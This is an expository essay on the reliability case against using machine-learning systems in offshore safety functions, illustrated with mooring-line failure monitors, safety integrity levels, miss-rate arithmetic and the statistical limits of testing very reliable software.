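# The engineering case against machine learning where one missed failure is catastrophic, and the professional duty to say no

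## Offshore safety barriers, learned systems and the argument for refusal

In machine learning, designers supply examples instead of writing out rules, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs come close to the right answers. Oil and gas companies already use such learned systems to forecast equipment faults, plan wells and guide underwater vehicles. Some engineers believe that learned systems should not be given any offshore job in which one missed failure can kill people or destroy the installation. Their main objection is that even if a system fails very rarely, nobody can establish how rarely with the confidence that such a job requires.

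Offshore engineering is a good place to examine this view, because engineers there have long had to state how reliable a safeguard must be, and companies have had to show that it meets that requirement.

### Hazards, barriers and demands

An offshore installation packs wells, pressurised gas, machinery and often living quarters into a small space at sea, and its designers most fear accidents that escalate. A blowout is an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas from a well. It usually starts as a kick, an inflow of fluid from the surrounding rock, which the drilling crew can contain if they notice it in time. Leaking gas can ignite. A floating installation can lose position if its mooring lines break or the thrusters that hold it in place push it away, and the drift can tear the pipes connecting it to the seabed. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, a talk for Norway's offshore safety regulator,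 the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), Bergh adds ship collisions, serious crane accidents and the hundred-year wave.

Under Norwegian regulation, no single component failure or mistake may lead to unacceptable consequences, so there must be independent barriers between the first fault and the accident. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) set out this principle in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the assurance company DNV for Havtil. A barrier is a measure meant to stop a hazard becoming an accident, or to limit the harm if it does. It can be technical (a gas detector and the valve it closes), operational (the driller's action in shutting the well) or organisational (a trained person with a defined role). Engineers often draw the arrangement as a bowtie, with the unwanted event at the knot, the threats that could cause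 it on the left, the possible consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides.

A safety function is a task that must succeed to prevent or limit an accident, such as detecting gas or shutting a valve. Each occasion that calls for it is a demand. Many safety functions go months or years between demands, so their faults are easy to overlook. A rarely used valve that has stuck open, for example, causes no trouble until someone needs to close it. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer discusses such hidden failures in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superhuman AI.

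The company that operates the field must show that risk is under control. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), all of Havtil, explain that Norwegian regulations mostly state the required result and leave the means open, but an operator that prefers a new solution must be able to document that it reaches the same level of safety. An operator that cannot document this has not met the rule, even if nobody can show that the new solution is dangerous.

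### Putting a number on reliability

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety function does not work when a demand comes. A shutdown valve with a PFD of 0.01 would fail to close, on average, on one demand in a hundred. The international standard IEC 61508 divides required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions with rare demands, no more than about one a year, the bands are these:

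| Level | PFD | Failures, on average |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 1 demand in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

For functions that must work without pause, the standard sets a rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

The required PFD depends on how often demands come and how much risk the company will accept. The former ExxonMobil engineer estimates, very roughly, that the highest risk oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. If a demand comes once in ten years and every failure on demand kills one person, the PFD must be no higher than 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, the line between SIL 2 and SIL 3. An accident that could kill a hundred people would require an even lower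 PFD.

Part of a PFD comes from faults that go undetected between tests. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year and the crew tests it every T years, a fault goes undetected for half that interval on average, so the PFD is about λT/2. With an illustrative rate of one hidden fault per hundred years and one test a year, the PFD is 0.005, which is inside the SIL 2 band. If the crew tests only every three years, the PFD rises to 0.015 and the valve drops to SIL 1.

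Engineers calculate failure probabilities for the physical parts of a safety function but not for its software. The standards prescribe such strict methods for specifying, designing and checking software that engineers treat its contribution to the failure probability as negligible next to the hardware's. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification is open to criticism, and add that safety standards across industries rely on it for lack of a better alternative. A SIL is therefore partly a claim about how people built the system.

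Even after meeting a target, the company must keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains, under the rule called ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). Suppose a second gas detector costs 1.2 million kroner and would avert harm that the company values at 1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the detector, but ALARP would not, because the cost exceeds the gain by only a fifth. Companies often apply the rule to medium risks and treat high ones as unacceptable. ALARP can also count in favour of a learned system. If one would catch faults that nobody catches today, and at low cost, the company needs a reason for leaving it out.

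### How engineers fit and test a learned system

Engineers might train software to detect a broken mooring line from the motion of a floating installation. They gather records of motion and label each one "intact" or "broken". They then choose a type of model, in effect a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the records through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the average error. The result is a formula that no person wrote and that, in larger models, no one can read as a set of rules.

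The engineers then test the formula on records they kept out of the training and count two kinds of mistake: missed failures, where the system does not report a broken line, and false alarms, where it reports a break that is not there. The output is usually a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. Lowering this threshold gives fewer missed failures but more false alarms.

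A single accuracy figure does not show this trade-off. If one record in a hundred shows a broken line, a program that always answers "intact" is 99 per cent accurate and misses every break. Lootz and colleagues mention test accuracies of 70, 80 or 90 per cent for many current models. Even if 90 per cent were the share of real faults detected, a safety function that relied on that detector alone would have a PFD of at least 0.1, at the weak edge of SIL 1. Those who argue for refusal would also reject a system that missed nothing in its test, because they doubt how much a test can establish.

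### Advice, control and safety functions

The consequences of a missed failure depend on how a learned system's output is used. In an advice role, a person reads the output and decides what to do. In a control role, the system operates equipment during normal work. In a safety-function role, it detects the dangerous condition or triggers the response. Lootz, of Havtil, divides the uses slightly differently in *KI og det viktige vedlikeholdet* ("AI and the important maintenance"), into decision support, control and monitoring, and robotics. A robot can serve in any of the three roles, so it makes more sense here to sort robots by the job they do.

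Most offshore uses of machine learning are advisory. Lootz and colleagues list condition-based maintenance, production optimisation, energy saving, the planning of well operations and image recognition for corrosion. Companies have added others in 2026. The vendor DrillDocs (2026) announced in June that the operator Aker BP was extending DrillDocs's camera system to another drilling rig, where software measures the rock fragments that come up from the well and alerts the crew to early signs of an unstable borehole. The trade magazine Offshore (2026) reported that ARO Drilling, which works in Saudi Arabia, would use computer vision on nine rigs to check protective equipment and access to danger zones. The magazine also reported, in *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning*, that Equinor uses AI to interpret seismic surveys and plan wells. Aker BP announced in *Demonstrated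 the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* that it intends to have AI agents working on maintenance and planning from the first day at Yggdrasil, a large North Sea development that it will run from a control room on land.

Learned systems are used less often to control equipment. Lootz and colleagues name automated crane operations, automated drilling under human supervision, and managed pressure drilling, in which equipment continuously adjusts the pressure in the well. Autonomous underwater inspection vehicles are among the few systems that work without a human watching. Markussen and colleagues expect little resistance to them because a collision would often do little damage.

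Havtil has been strict with unproven drilling automation. In *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026), it ordered the operator Vår Energi to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using automated drilling technology, and to meet them before the systems go into use. *Offshore* reports a similar demand to Equinor over the Novos drilling system. Neither account describes the drilling software as learned, so the cases are evidence of how the regulator treats new automation in general.

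Markussen and colleagues thought the industry was unlikely to introduce AI into dedicated safety functions in the short term. Offshore safety logic is simple (a valve closes when a pressure passes a limit), so the extra complexity is hard to justify and the burden of proof is heavy. They allowed that a learned system might one day trigger a safety function that only a person can trigger now. Lootz and colleagues, however, cite the chief executive of a major operator who favours AI surveillance of safety barriers, on the ground that one AI agent can handle thousands of the logics that programmers now set barrier by barrier. In a hypothetical failure from Bergh's talk, a system that detects kicks and responds with a series of commands has been trained on too few unusual cases, and it misses a kick because it does not recognise the combination of readings that signals it.

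A product's role depends on how people use it, whatever its label says. A maintenance forecaster only gives advice, yet Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may cite advisory systems as a reason to test equipment less often. In the valve example above, testing every three years instead of every year tripled the PFD, even though the shutdown function contained no learned software. The role of mooring-line monitoring can also change once the crew stops looking for broken lines by other means.

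Inspection robots may also come to perform safety functions. Aker BP is trying one on its unmanned Fenris platform before production starts, and Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform* (2026) mentions support during incidents as a possible later task. According to PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí*, a Vietnamese trade report, robots at Yggdrasil will gradually take over routine inspection and gas leak detection, and Havtil found that Aker BP's plans for them broke the rules on qualifying technology and identifying risk. Havtil's own notice of its May audit, *Aker BP Yggdrasil industrial ICT safety instrumented functions* (2026), lists a breach over the qualification of automated sequences. As long as fixed detectors still cover the area, a robot that detects gas provides additional information. If the company came to rely on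 the robot to find leaks, the robot would be performing a safety function, even if it had been bought under another label.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for refusal concerns that last role, including the cases where a system has slipped into it.

1. In some functions, one missed failure is catastrophic.
2. Such a function needs a low PFD, and the people responsible need good grounds for believing that the PFD is low.
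3. Testing cannot supply those grounds.
4. For learned systems, neither can the other usual grounds, such as a strict development process, an understanding of how the thing works, or a record of past service.
5. People and other safeguards do not reliably make up the difference.

So nobody should give a learned system that function, and a professional should not approve or sell one for that use.

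This argument is a reconstruction: different people hold different parts of it, and none of the works cited so far defends the whole. Markussen and colleagues come close to premise 3 when they write that passing every test is not sufficient evidence that safety-critical software is safe. But their claim covers all software, and they think AI will in many cases worsen a familiar problem without changing its nature, which fits poorly with premise 4. Their usual remedy is an independent barrier, which they believe often works.

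Havtil's staff supply material for premises 4 and 5. In *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Havtil's Lootz says that established technology has years of experience and historical data behind it, which AI mostly lacks. She also criticises companies that count on a person to step in when the system fails. Markussen and colleagues report that the standards recommend crediting a barrier that a human must activate with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. That corresponds to a PFD of 0.1, a hundred times too high for the example that needed 0.001. In *Follow up of artificial intelligence and safety*, Havtil says that AI in a barrier function has to meet the same requirements as anything else there. It does not conclude that companies must keep learned systems out of barriers.

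The former ExxonMobil engineer comes closest to the conclusion, writing that mature industries do not begin operations whose safety they cannot guarantee at the required level of confidence. But the essay is about superhuman AI and human extinction, so its principle applies to valves and gas detectors only by analogy.

The premises concern grounds for belief and don't claim that learned systems fail often. A detector might have a true PFD of 0.0001, but if nobody can tell it apart from one with a PFD of 0.05, premise 2 is not satisfied, and the argument treats the two alike. This is the argument's main attraction for engineers who have to sign for a system, though critics can fairly object that it will sometimes exclude a good one.

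The argument needs two further assumptions. The first is that refusing the system leaves the installation no worse off, since the five premises do not compare the system with whatever would do the job instead. An engineer could accept all five and still install it if the present arrangement is a tired operator looking at a screen. The second is a rule about professional conduct, which is needed to get from "nobody should use it" to "a professional should not approve or sell it", because approving, advising and selling are different acts and the people who do them do not all owe the same duties.

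## When a single missed failure is catastrophic

Premise 1 is easy to accept as long as nobody asks what "catastrophic" means. In this argument, a missed failure is catastrophic when three conditions hold together:

1. The consequence is intolerable: people die, or the company loses the installation.
2. No later safeguard is likely to stop the accident.
3. Nobody has time to correct the mistake before the harm occurs.

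All three conditions concern the detector's surroundings, not how good the detector is. The same missed gas leak could be catastrophic on a crowded platform with one detector and a nuisance on an unmanned platform with several. "Likely" and "time" are matters of degree, so engineers will disagree about some cases, such as a broken mooring line.

### From one broken line to a damaged riser

An FPSO (floating production, storage and offloading vessel) is a ship-like installation that processes oil at sea, stores it and transfers it to tankers. Mooring lines of chain, wire or polyester rope anchor it to the seabed. They give a little when wind, waves and current push the vessel, then pull it back. The risers, the pipes that bring oil and gas up from the seabed, can tolerate only limited movement. AMOG, an engineering consultancy that sells mooring-monitoring software, regards protecting the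 risers as the mooring system's main safety task.

When a mooring line breaks, the other lines carry its load. *NEMO*, Sa'ad's 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of São Paulo, explains that the extra strain makes the remaining lines deteriorate faster and may damage some of them. According to AMOG, designers usually allow for one missing line, so a vessel with ten lines should stay in place with nine. But AMOG attributes most breaks to corrosion, fatigue and faults in manufacture, installation or design, and all the lines on a vessel are exposed to the same causes. Maslin's *Mooring line failures attract industry attention* reports an example from Kai-Tung Ma, a mooring specialist at Chevron. A chain on the Dalia installation broke near the anchor, and two years later another break followed in almost exactly the same place.

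The production vessel Petrojarl Banff lost its position in a storm on the night of 8 December 2011, about 190 km east of Aberdeen. Five of its ten anchors lost tension and the vessel moved up to 250 metres, according to the UK Government's official statement, *North Sea storage and production vessels* (2011). All 67 people on the Banff and a linked storage vessel were safe. The isolation valves on the seabed were closed, so at most about 120 tonnes of pipeline contents could have escaped, and nobody had reported pollution. Offshore's *North Sea FPSO withdrawn following storm impact* (2012) reported that damage to the risers forced the vessel off the field. AMOG gives an estimated insured loss of $300 million and two and a half years of downtime.

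Ten months earlier, a storm had broken four of the ten chains on another North Sea vessel, the Gryphon Alpha. Offshore (2011) reported that 74 people left for a nearby platform, 43 essential crew stayed aboard, and two crew members had minor injuries. Ma put the cost of reinstating the vessel at about $1.8 billion. By contrast, the Banff stayed on station when two of its ten lines lost tension in January 2016, according to OE Digital's *FPSO suffers mooring failure in storm*.

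Nobody died in either of the 2011 accidents, so they might not count as catastrophes under a strict reading of the definition above. But they show that a mooring failure can happen with dozens of people aboard and put an installation out of use for years. They are weaker evidence about missed failures. The official who issued the Banff statement blamed the night's weather and did not mention an earlier break that the crew had overlooked. Ma described a more relevant case to Maslin, in which a crew with no monitoring system learned of a mooring failure only when they saw a fixed platform that seemed to be moving away from them.

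Published counts of mooring failures roughly agree. Ma found 21 between 2001 and 2011, nine of them involving several lines. The engineering firm Granherne listed 23 since 2000 and classed four as catastrophic, with riser failure and a long shutdown. DNV GL (2019), the assurance company now called DNV, counted an average of about two a year from 2000 to 2013. CoreMarine's *Mooring line integrity for floating offshore assets*, a vendor's white paper, reports one to two a year since 2001 and warns that companies under-report them. Havtil's *Sammendragsrapport 2025* (2026) records six cases of damage to structures and marine systems in Norwegian waters in 2025 and nine in 2024, but these recent figures are harder to compare because the category is wider than moorings.

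AMOG cites a rate of 0.0025 breaks per mooring line per year. For a vessel with eight lines, this gives 0.0025 × 8 = 0.02, or a 2 per cent chance of a break each year. According to Oilfield Technology's *Monitoring mooring reliability*, DNV GL calibrated its mooring standard to a much lower probability of failure, 0.0001 for a single line. If that is a yearly figure, the rate AMOG cites is 25 times as high.

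Whether a single unnoticed line break becomes catastrophic depends partly on the weather. In calm weather the other lines hold, and the crew may have weeks to find the break. If a storm arrives first, the vessel faces it without its designed safety margin, and by then nobody can replace the line.

### A learned monitor for broken lines

Mooring failure detection systems are supposed to alert people on board in real time, according to *Mooring failure detection systems for floating offshore installations* from HSE, Britain's safety regulator. When HSE surveyed the market, the systems on sale measured tension or used sonar or visual methods. In May 2019, DNV GL announced Smart Mooring, a machine learning system meant to replace physical tension sensors, which the company described as costly to maintain and prone to early failure (DNV GL, 2019). Its inputs are the vessel's GPS position and its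 acceleration along and around three axes, according to JPT's *Machine Learning Can Make Mooring Safer and More Cost Effective*.

Motion can reveal a broken line because a moored vessel behaves roughly like a weight on springs. It swings slowly from side to side with a period of

T = 2π√(m/k),

where m is the mass of the vessel and the water that moves with it, and k is the stiffness of the moorings. Suppose, for illustration, that ten identical lines each supply a tenth of the stiffness. If one breaks, k falls by a tenth and the period grows by a factor of 1/√0.9, or about 5 per cent. The vessel also settles at a slightly different position and heading.

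Loading the vessel with oil also lengthens the period. An 11 per cent increase in m lengthens it by the same 5 per cent, so a program that used the period alone could not distinguish a full cargo from a broken line. Kang, Tcherniguin and colleagues (2021), in *An AI-Based Detection System for Mooring Line Failure*, therefore relate changes in period and average heading to the vessel's position and mass. Sa'ad instead uses one neural network to predict how the vessel would move, at several loading levels, if every line were intact, and a second program to classify the difference between the predicted and measured motion.

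DNV GL claimed that its algorithm correctly identified the condition of the mooring lines in more than 99 per cent of simulated test cases. The May release mentions more than 4,000 cases, all for one vessel moored by a turret, a structure around which the hull can turn. DNV GL planned pilot studies on other types of vessel for the rest of 2019.

Published field evidence remains thin. *Application of machine learning techniques as a means of mooring integrity monitoring* (Gumley, Marcollo and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier investigation that used measurements from a real FPSO before and after one mooring line failed. The model reproduced the vessel's normal response well enough to reveal changes in the mooring, but one break cannot establish a miss rate. A 2023 conference paper by Sidarta and colleagues also used field data, but according to its title the failures were artificial.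 In 2021 the classification society ABS qualified a machine-learning mooring monitor from SBM Offshore, a builder of FPSOs, for integration into offshore systems, but its announcement (ABS, 2021) gave no miss rate. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations, which do not establish how well the detectors would work at sea.

Janas, Milne and Whelan (2021), in *Application of a convolutional neural network for mooring failure identification*, trained a network on images of a turret's simulated path and found lower accuracy in mild conditions, when the turret barely moved. A larger, retrained network did significantly better. The weakness matters because many mooring lines break without a storm, and a monitor that recognises the break only once the sea is rough may miss the calm period when the crew still has time to act.

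### Accuracy and miss rate

The miss rate is the share of real failures that a system does not report. The program that always answers "intact" has a miss rate of 100 per cent, however high its accuracy.

Even for a detector that does find breaks, an accuracy of 99 per cent does not determine the miss rate. Suppose a detector makes 40 errors in 4,000 test cases, close to the number DNV GL used, and 2 per cent of the cases, or 80, contain a broken line. The detector could have missed none of the breaks, if all 40 errors were false alarms, or half of them, if all 40 were misses. DNV GL did not state in its release how many cases had a broken line or how the errors divided.

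A low accuracy score can also be misleading. Jebari, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Mooring Failure Detection for FPSOs*, compared two designs on simulated data. Their single-step network classified two broken moorings as intact. The two-step design first identified the affected group of lines, then the individual line within it. Its overall accuracy was only 83.7 per cent, but it chose the right group every time, and its errors were in identifying the individual line. A crew can tolerate a warning that names a line next to the broken one. On this small test, the two-step design looks safer than a system that is 99 per cent accurate but whose few errors are all missed failures.

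A safety decision depends on both the miss rate and how often lines break. If a vessel has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a break, in line with AMOG's rate, and its monitor misses 1 per cent of breaks, the yearly chance of an undetected break is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or once in 5,000 years. With a miss rate of 10 per cent, it is 0.002, or once in 500 years. The table extends the calculation to 190 vessels, the number AMOG assumes for the world fleet.

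| Assumed miss rate | Undetected breaks per vessel per year | Undetected breaks per year, 190 vessels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no detection at all) | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.038 |

An operator with one vessel would probably never see the difference between the last two rows. Across the fleet, an undetected break would occur every two or three years in one case and every 26 years in the other.

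Calculating these figures requires a miss rate per break, but simulation studies usually count errors per test case. A broken line stays broken, so a monitor has many chances to report it. The system that Kang and colleagues tested analyses two hours of motion at a time and updates its answer every 20 minutes. If each reading had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing the break, two consecutive readings would both miss it only once in 10,000 times. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a flat sea that hides the break at noon will probably still hide it at 12:20. Tests on separate records don't measure the useful figure, which is the share of breaks that remain unreported until it is too late to act.

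Frequent readings also limit how far the designer can lower the alarm threshold. One reading every 20 minutes makes 26,280 a year. If 1 per cent triggered false alarms, the crew would receive about 263 a year, compared with one real break every 50 years.

### "99% correct is 100% wrong"

Some people in the industry draw a much simpler conclusion from the danger of rare errors, that a system must be perfect. In *Patience in AI Development Is a Virtue*, a guest editorial in JPT, Shane McArdle, chief executive of the software company Kongsberg Digital, repeats the saying that 99 per cent accurate is 100 per cent wrong. He says that anything less than perfect is unacceptable in oil and gas and other industries with heavy equipment.

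No barrier meets that standard. Where the risk allows it, companies rely on shutdown valves that fail on one demand in a hundred. McArdle's practical advice is milder than his slogan. He recommends testing in controlled conditions, having experts validate critical decisions and starting with routine work. He wants companies to adopt AI patiently, unlike the engineers who would refuse it.

A better test is to multiply the miss rate by how often the failure occurs and by the consequence of missing it. If a pump bearing fails once a year and each missed failure costs $50,000, a 1 per cent miss rate gives an expected loss of $500 a year. In the mooring example, if we assume pessimistically that every undetected break ends in a loss the size of the Banff's, the same miss rate gives an expected loss of 0.0002 × $300 million = $60,000 a year, 120 times as much. A company could reasonably accept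 the first detector but require much better performance from the second, even though the two are equally "correct".

Companies also set a ceiling on the yearly chance of a death. The former ExxonMobil engineer's rough figure was 1 in 10,000 for one death from a single source. If we assume that one undetected break in ten kills someone, the monitor with a 1 per cent miss rate would bring that chance to 1 in 50,000, well under the ceiling. With a 10 per cent miss rate, the chance would be 1 in 5,000, twice the ceiling. So a miss rate of 1 per cent can be good enough even when a miss might kill. This contradicts the slogan but not Premise 1, which concerns how much harm one miss can do and does not demand perfection.

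### Harder cases

McArdle's example is a wrong forecast of how long a critical machine part will last. On an offshore installation, the part might be a bearing in a gas compressor, with learned software forecasting when to replace it. If the software misses a failing bearing, the usual result is lost production and a repair bill. A bad enough breakdown could release gas, but if the compressor has a separate vibration sensor to stop it first, backed by gas detectors and shutdown valves, these safeguards will probably prevent an accident. The miss is then expensive but not catastrophic, unless the company has used the forecasts to justify testing the safeguards less often.

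Early detection of a well influx, or kick, comes much closer to meeting the definition. A blowout can kill the crew. The blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the well, can still shut the well in, but normally someone has to decide to close it. A crew that has not noticed the influx has no reason to, so a missed kick keeps this later safeguard from being used in time. Gas also expands as it rises, and gas that has passed the preventer can reach the rig even if the crew closes the valves.

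Havtil counted 15 well control incidents in Norway in 2025 and classed one as serious, so most influxes do not become disasters. The count doesn't show how crews noticed each influx, or how they would have fared with a learned detector as their only warning. The detector's misses leave the rig no worse off if the driller keeps watching the flow and volume of drilling fluid as carefully as before, but if the detector is the only warning, one miss can meet all three conditions.

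Corrosion usually leaves more time because it thins a mooring chain gradually. Coraddu et al. (2024), in *Floating offshore wind turbine mooring line sections health status nowcasting*, call regular physical inspection the current "golden standard" for monitoring such damage. Software that searches inspection images for corrosion may miss a patch this year and find it next year. The number of chances it gets depends on the schedule, and Maslin reports that mooring inspections range from annual to once every five years. If visible corrosion takes four years to become dangerous, annual inspections provide four chances to catch it, while five-yearly inspections provide one chance in most cases and none in one case out of five. Repeated images will not always help, since a patch covered by marine growth may be just as hard to recognise the next time. Sa'ad also notes that images from underwater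 vehicles often have low resolution.

The last case is an advisory tool that has replaced an inspection. Suppose a company inspects its moorings every year and has no monitor. The chance of a line breaking is 2 per cent a year. Inspections find every broken line, so a break goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The vessel therefore spends 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 per cent, of its time with a broken line that nobody knows about. If the company then buys a monitor that reports 90 per cent of breaks at once, and keeps the annual inspections, the share falls to 0.1 per cent.

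Encouraged by this, the company stretches the inspections to every five years. A break that the monitor misses now goes unnoticed for two and a half years on average, and the share rises to 0.02 × 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. That is still half the original figure, but if the monitor missed 20 per cent of breaks, the share would equal the original figure. Above that rate, the company has made the vessel less safe by buying the monitor and cutting the inspections. Inspectors can also find a corroded chain before it breaks, while a motion-based monitor may show nothing until the line breaks.

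The software is still advisory, and its miss rate has not changed. But the company has cut the inspections that served as a later safeguard, which leaves much less time to correct a miss. A miss that the next annual inspection would once have caught can now last through several winters of storms.

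## How much testing a very low failure rate would need

Mooring lines on a single vessel break too rarely for its crew to learn from experience how many breaks the monitor misses, so engineers have to test the monitor on far more breaks than the vessel will ever have. Premise 3 of the argument for refusal is that no feasible amount of testing is enough. Whether that is true depends on how low the miss rate must be and whether engineers can produce enough realistic breaks for the tests.

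### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose engineers present a monitor with n broken lines. If its true miss rate is p, it reports all n breaks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor monitor can therefore pass a short test by luck. One that misses 1 per cent of breaks has a 37 per cent chance of reporting all 100 breaks in a 100-break test.

For 95 per cent confidence, the engineers make the test so long that a monitor with a miss rate of p or worse would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. For any confidence C, they need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

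n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

The table shows the results, along with the longer tests that the engineers need if the monitor misses one break.

| Miss rate to rule out | No misses, 95% | No misses, 99% | One miss, 95% | One miss, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 46 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 473 | 662 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 | 6,636 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 | 66,381 |

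For small p, the first two columns are close to 3/p and 4.6/p. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the same figures, rounded, in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* and match them to the safety integrity levels (SILs). The four rows are the minimum requirements for SIL 1 to SIL 4.

The figures for one miss come from adding the chance of exactly one miss, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none. At 95 per cent confidence, a single miss lengthens the test by nearly 60 per cent, assuming the engineers do not change the program afterwards. If they repair it, they have a different program, and Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends the cautious approach of counting only the failure-free trials since the last repair.

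Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 per cent confidence in this calculation means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean result. It does not mean that the system being tested has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit.

A system that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.001 has only a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 2,995 breaks. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about 1 in 28,000, which is about 28 times lower than required.

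Only cases with a broken line count as trials for the miss rate. If 80 of the cases in DNV GL's simulated test contained a break, as in the earlier illustration, detecting all 80 would rule out only miss rates above 3.7 per cent. Real breaks are far too rare to provide enough trials. At the earlier estimate of 3.8 a year for the world fleet, collecting 299 breaks would take 79 years and collecting 2,995 would take almost 800, so engineers who want that many will have to simulate them.

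### What the calculation assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because assessors had told them that some developers wanted to derive a SIL just by putting their operating hours into the formula. This usually doesn't work, because the formula holds only under strict conditions.

The trials must be independent. Suppose a simulator produces 3,000 broken-line cases from 30 storms, 100 from each, and the monitor either catches every break in a storm or misses them all. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score rules out a miss rate of 10 per cent but not one of 1 per cent. Similarly, Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 related answers from a language model can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

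The test cases must also match the operational profile, meaning the conditions the system will meet in use and how often each occurs. Janas and colleagues' mooring network was less accurate in mild conditions. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1 per cent of breaks in rough seas and 5 per cent in calm ones. Testers who take nine in ten cases from rough seas will measure a miss rate of about 0.6 per cent, but the same monitor will miss 4.5 per cent of breaks in use if nine in ten happen in calm seas.

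Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two sets of conditions must be identical, not just similar. Their example is a program with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The maintainer's operating records leave that mode out, so they show no failures, but the program will fail for a new user whose equipment occasionally sends that combination. Zhao is more flexible and lets testers deliberately use more of the hard cases, provided they know how often each kind occurs and weight the results accordingly.

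Someone must know the right answer in every trial. This is easy in a simulation, where the engineers decide which line to break. At sea, a monitor may appear to have missed no breaks because nobody has yet found the ones it missed.

Finally, the system and everything it depends on must stay the same. Retraining the model changes the system, and a new position sensor may too. People can also be wrong about what a program depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not use GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

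### Software that runs without pause

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing a continuously running program would need if lives depended on it. In their model, the program receives K inputs an hour and has the same small chance p of failing on each one. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then

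1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, or very nearly 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ.

They took the kind of requirement that applies to aircraft controls, a failure probability of at most one in a billion over ten hours. At ten inputs a second, the program handles 360,000 inputs in that time, so it may fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion. The average time to a failure is then 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see the first. Running ten copies at once would cut the wait to 114,155 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to 114 years.

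These figures understate the testing needed, because a test that ends at the first failure gives a very uncertain estimate. By the formula in the last section, 95 per cent confidence would require one copy to run for about 3.4 million years without failing. Engineers could calculate a very low failure rate by multiplying the rates of several redundant programs, but this assumes that the programs fail independently, and experiments contradict that assumption.

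Using debugging records to show a very low failure rate can still take impractically long. The failure rate usually falls as programmers find and remove bugs. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these improvements and extends it to estimate the program's current failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

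Littlewood explains that the waiting times grow so fast because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove them early. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing one improves reliability less. In a command and control system he describes, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. He also cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years.

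He has a more basic objection to using debugging records to judge safety. The last repair may have introduced a new bug, and the program's history before the repair gives no evidence of how bad that bug is. This objection applies at least as strongly to learned systems. When a monitor misses a break, its developers would usually add similar cases to the training data and retrain it, which may cause it to miss breaks it used to catch.

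### Functions that are rarely needed but quick to test

Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that rarely receive inputs in service but can be tested quickly on each one, because testers can skip the wait between inputs. If each test takes R hours and the program fails on a given input with probability p, the expected time to the first failure in testing is R/p. For a required failure probability P over t hours of service, with K inputs per hour, that is approximately RKt/P, so a program that receives fewer inputs per hour needs proportionally less test time. The table shows their results for the same one-in-a-billion requirement, with each test taking a tenth of a second.

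| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Testers cannot choose K, because it depends on what the system does. A flight control system, for example, needs at least ten inputs a second. Slower systems usually do more computing on each input, so R may grow as K falls, which could cancel the saving. Testers also need time to check whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli concluded that very slow systems with fast tests can be measured this way, but that such systems usually fall outside the real-time software they were writing about.

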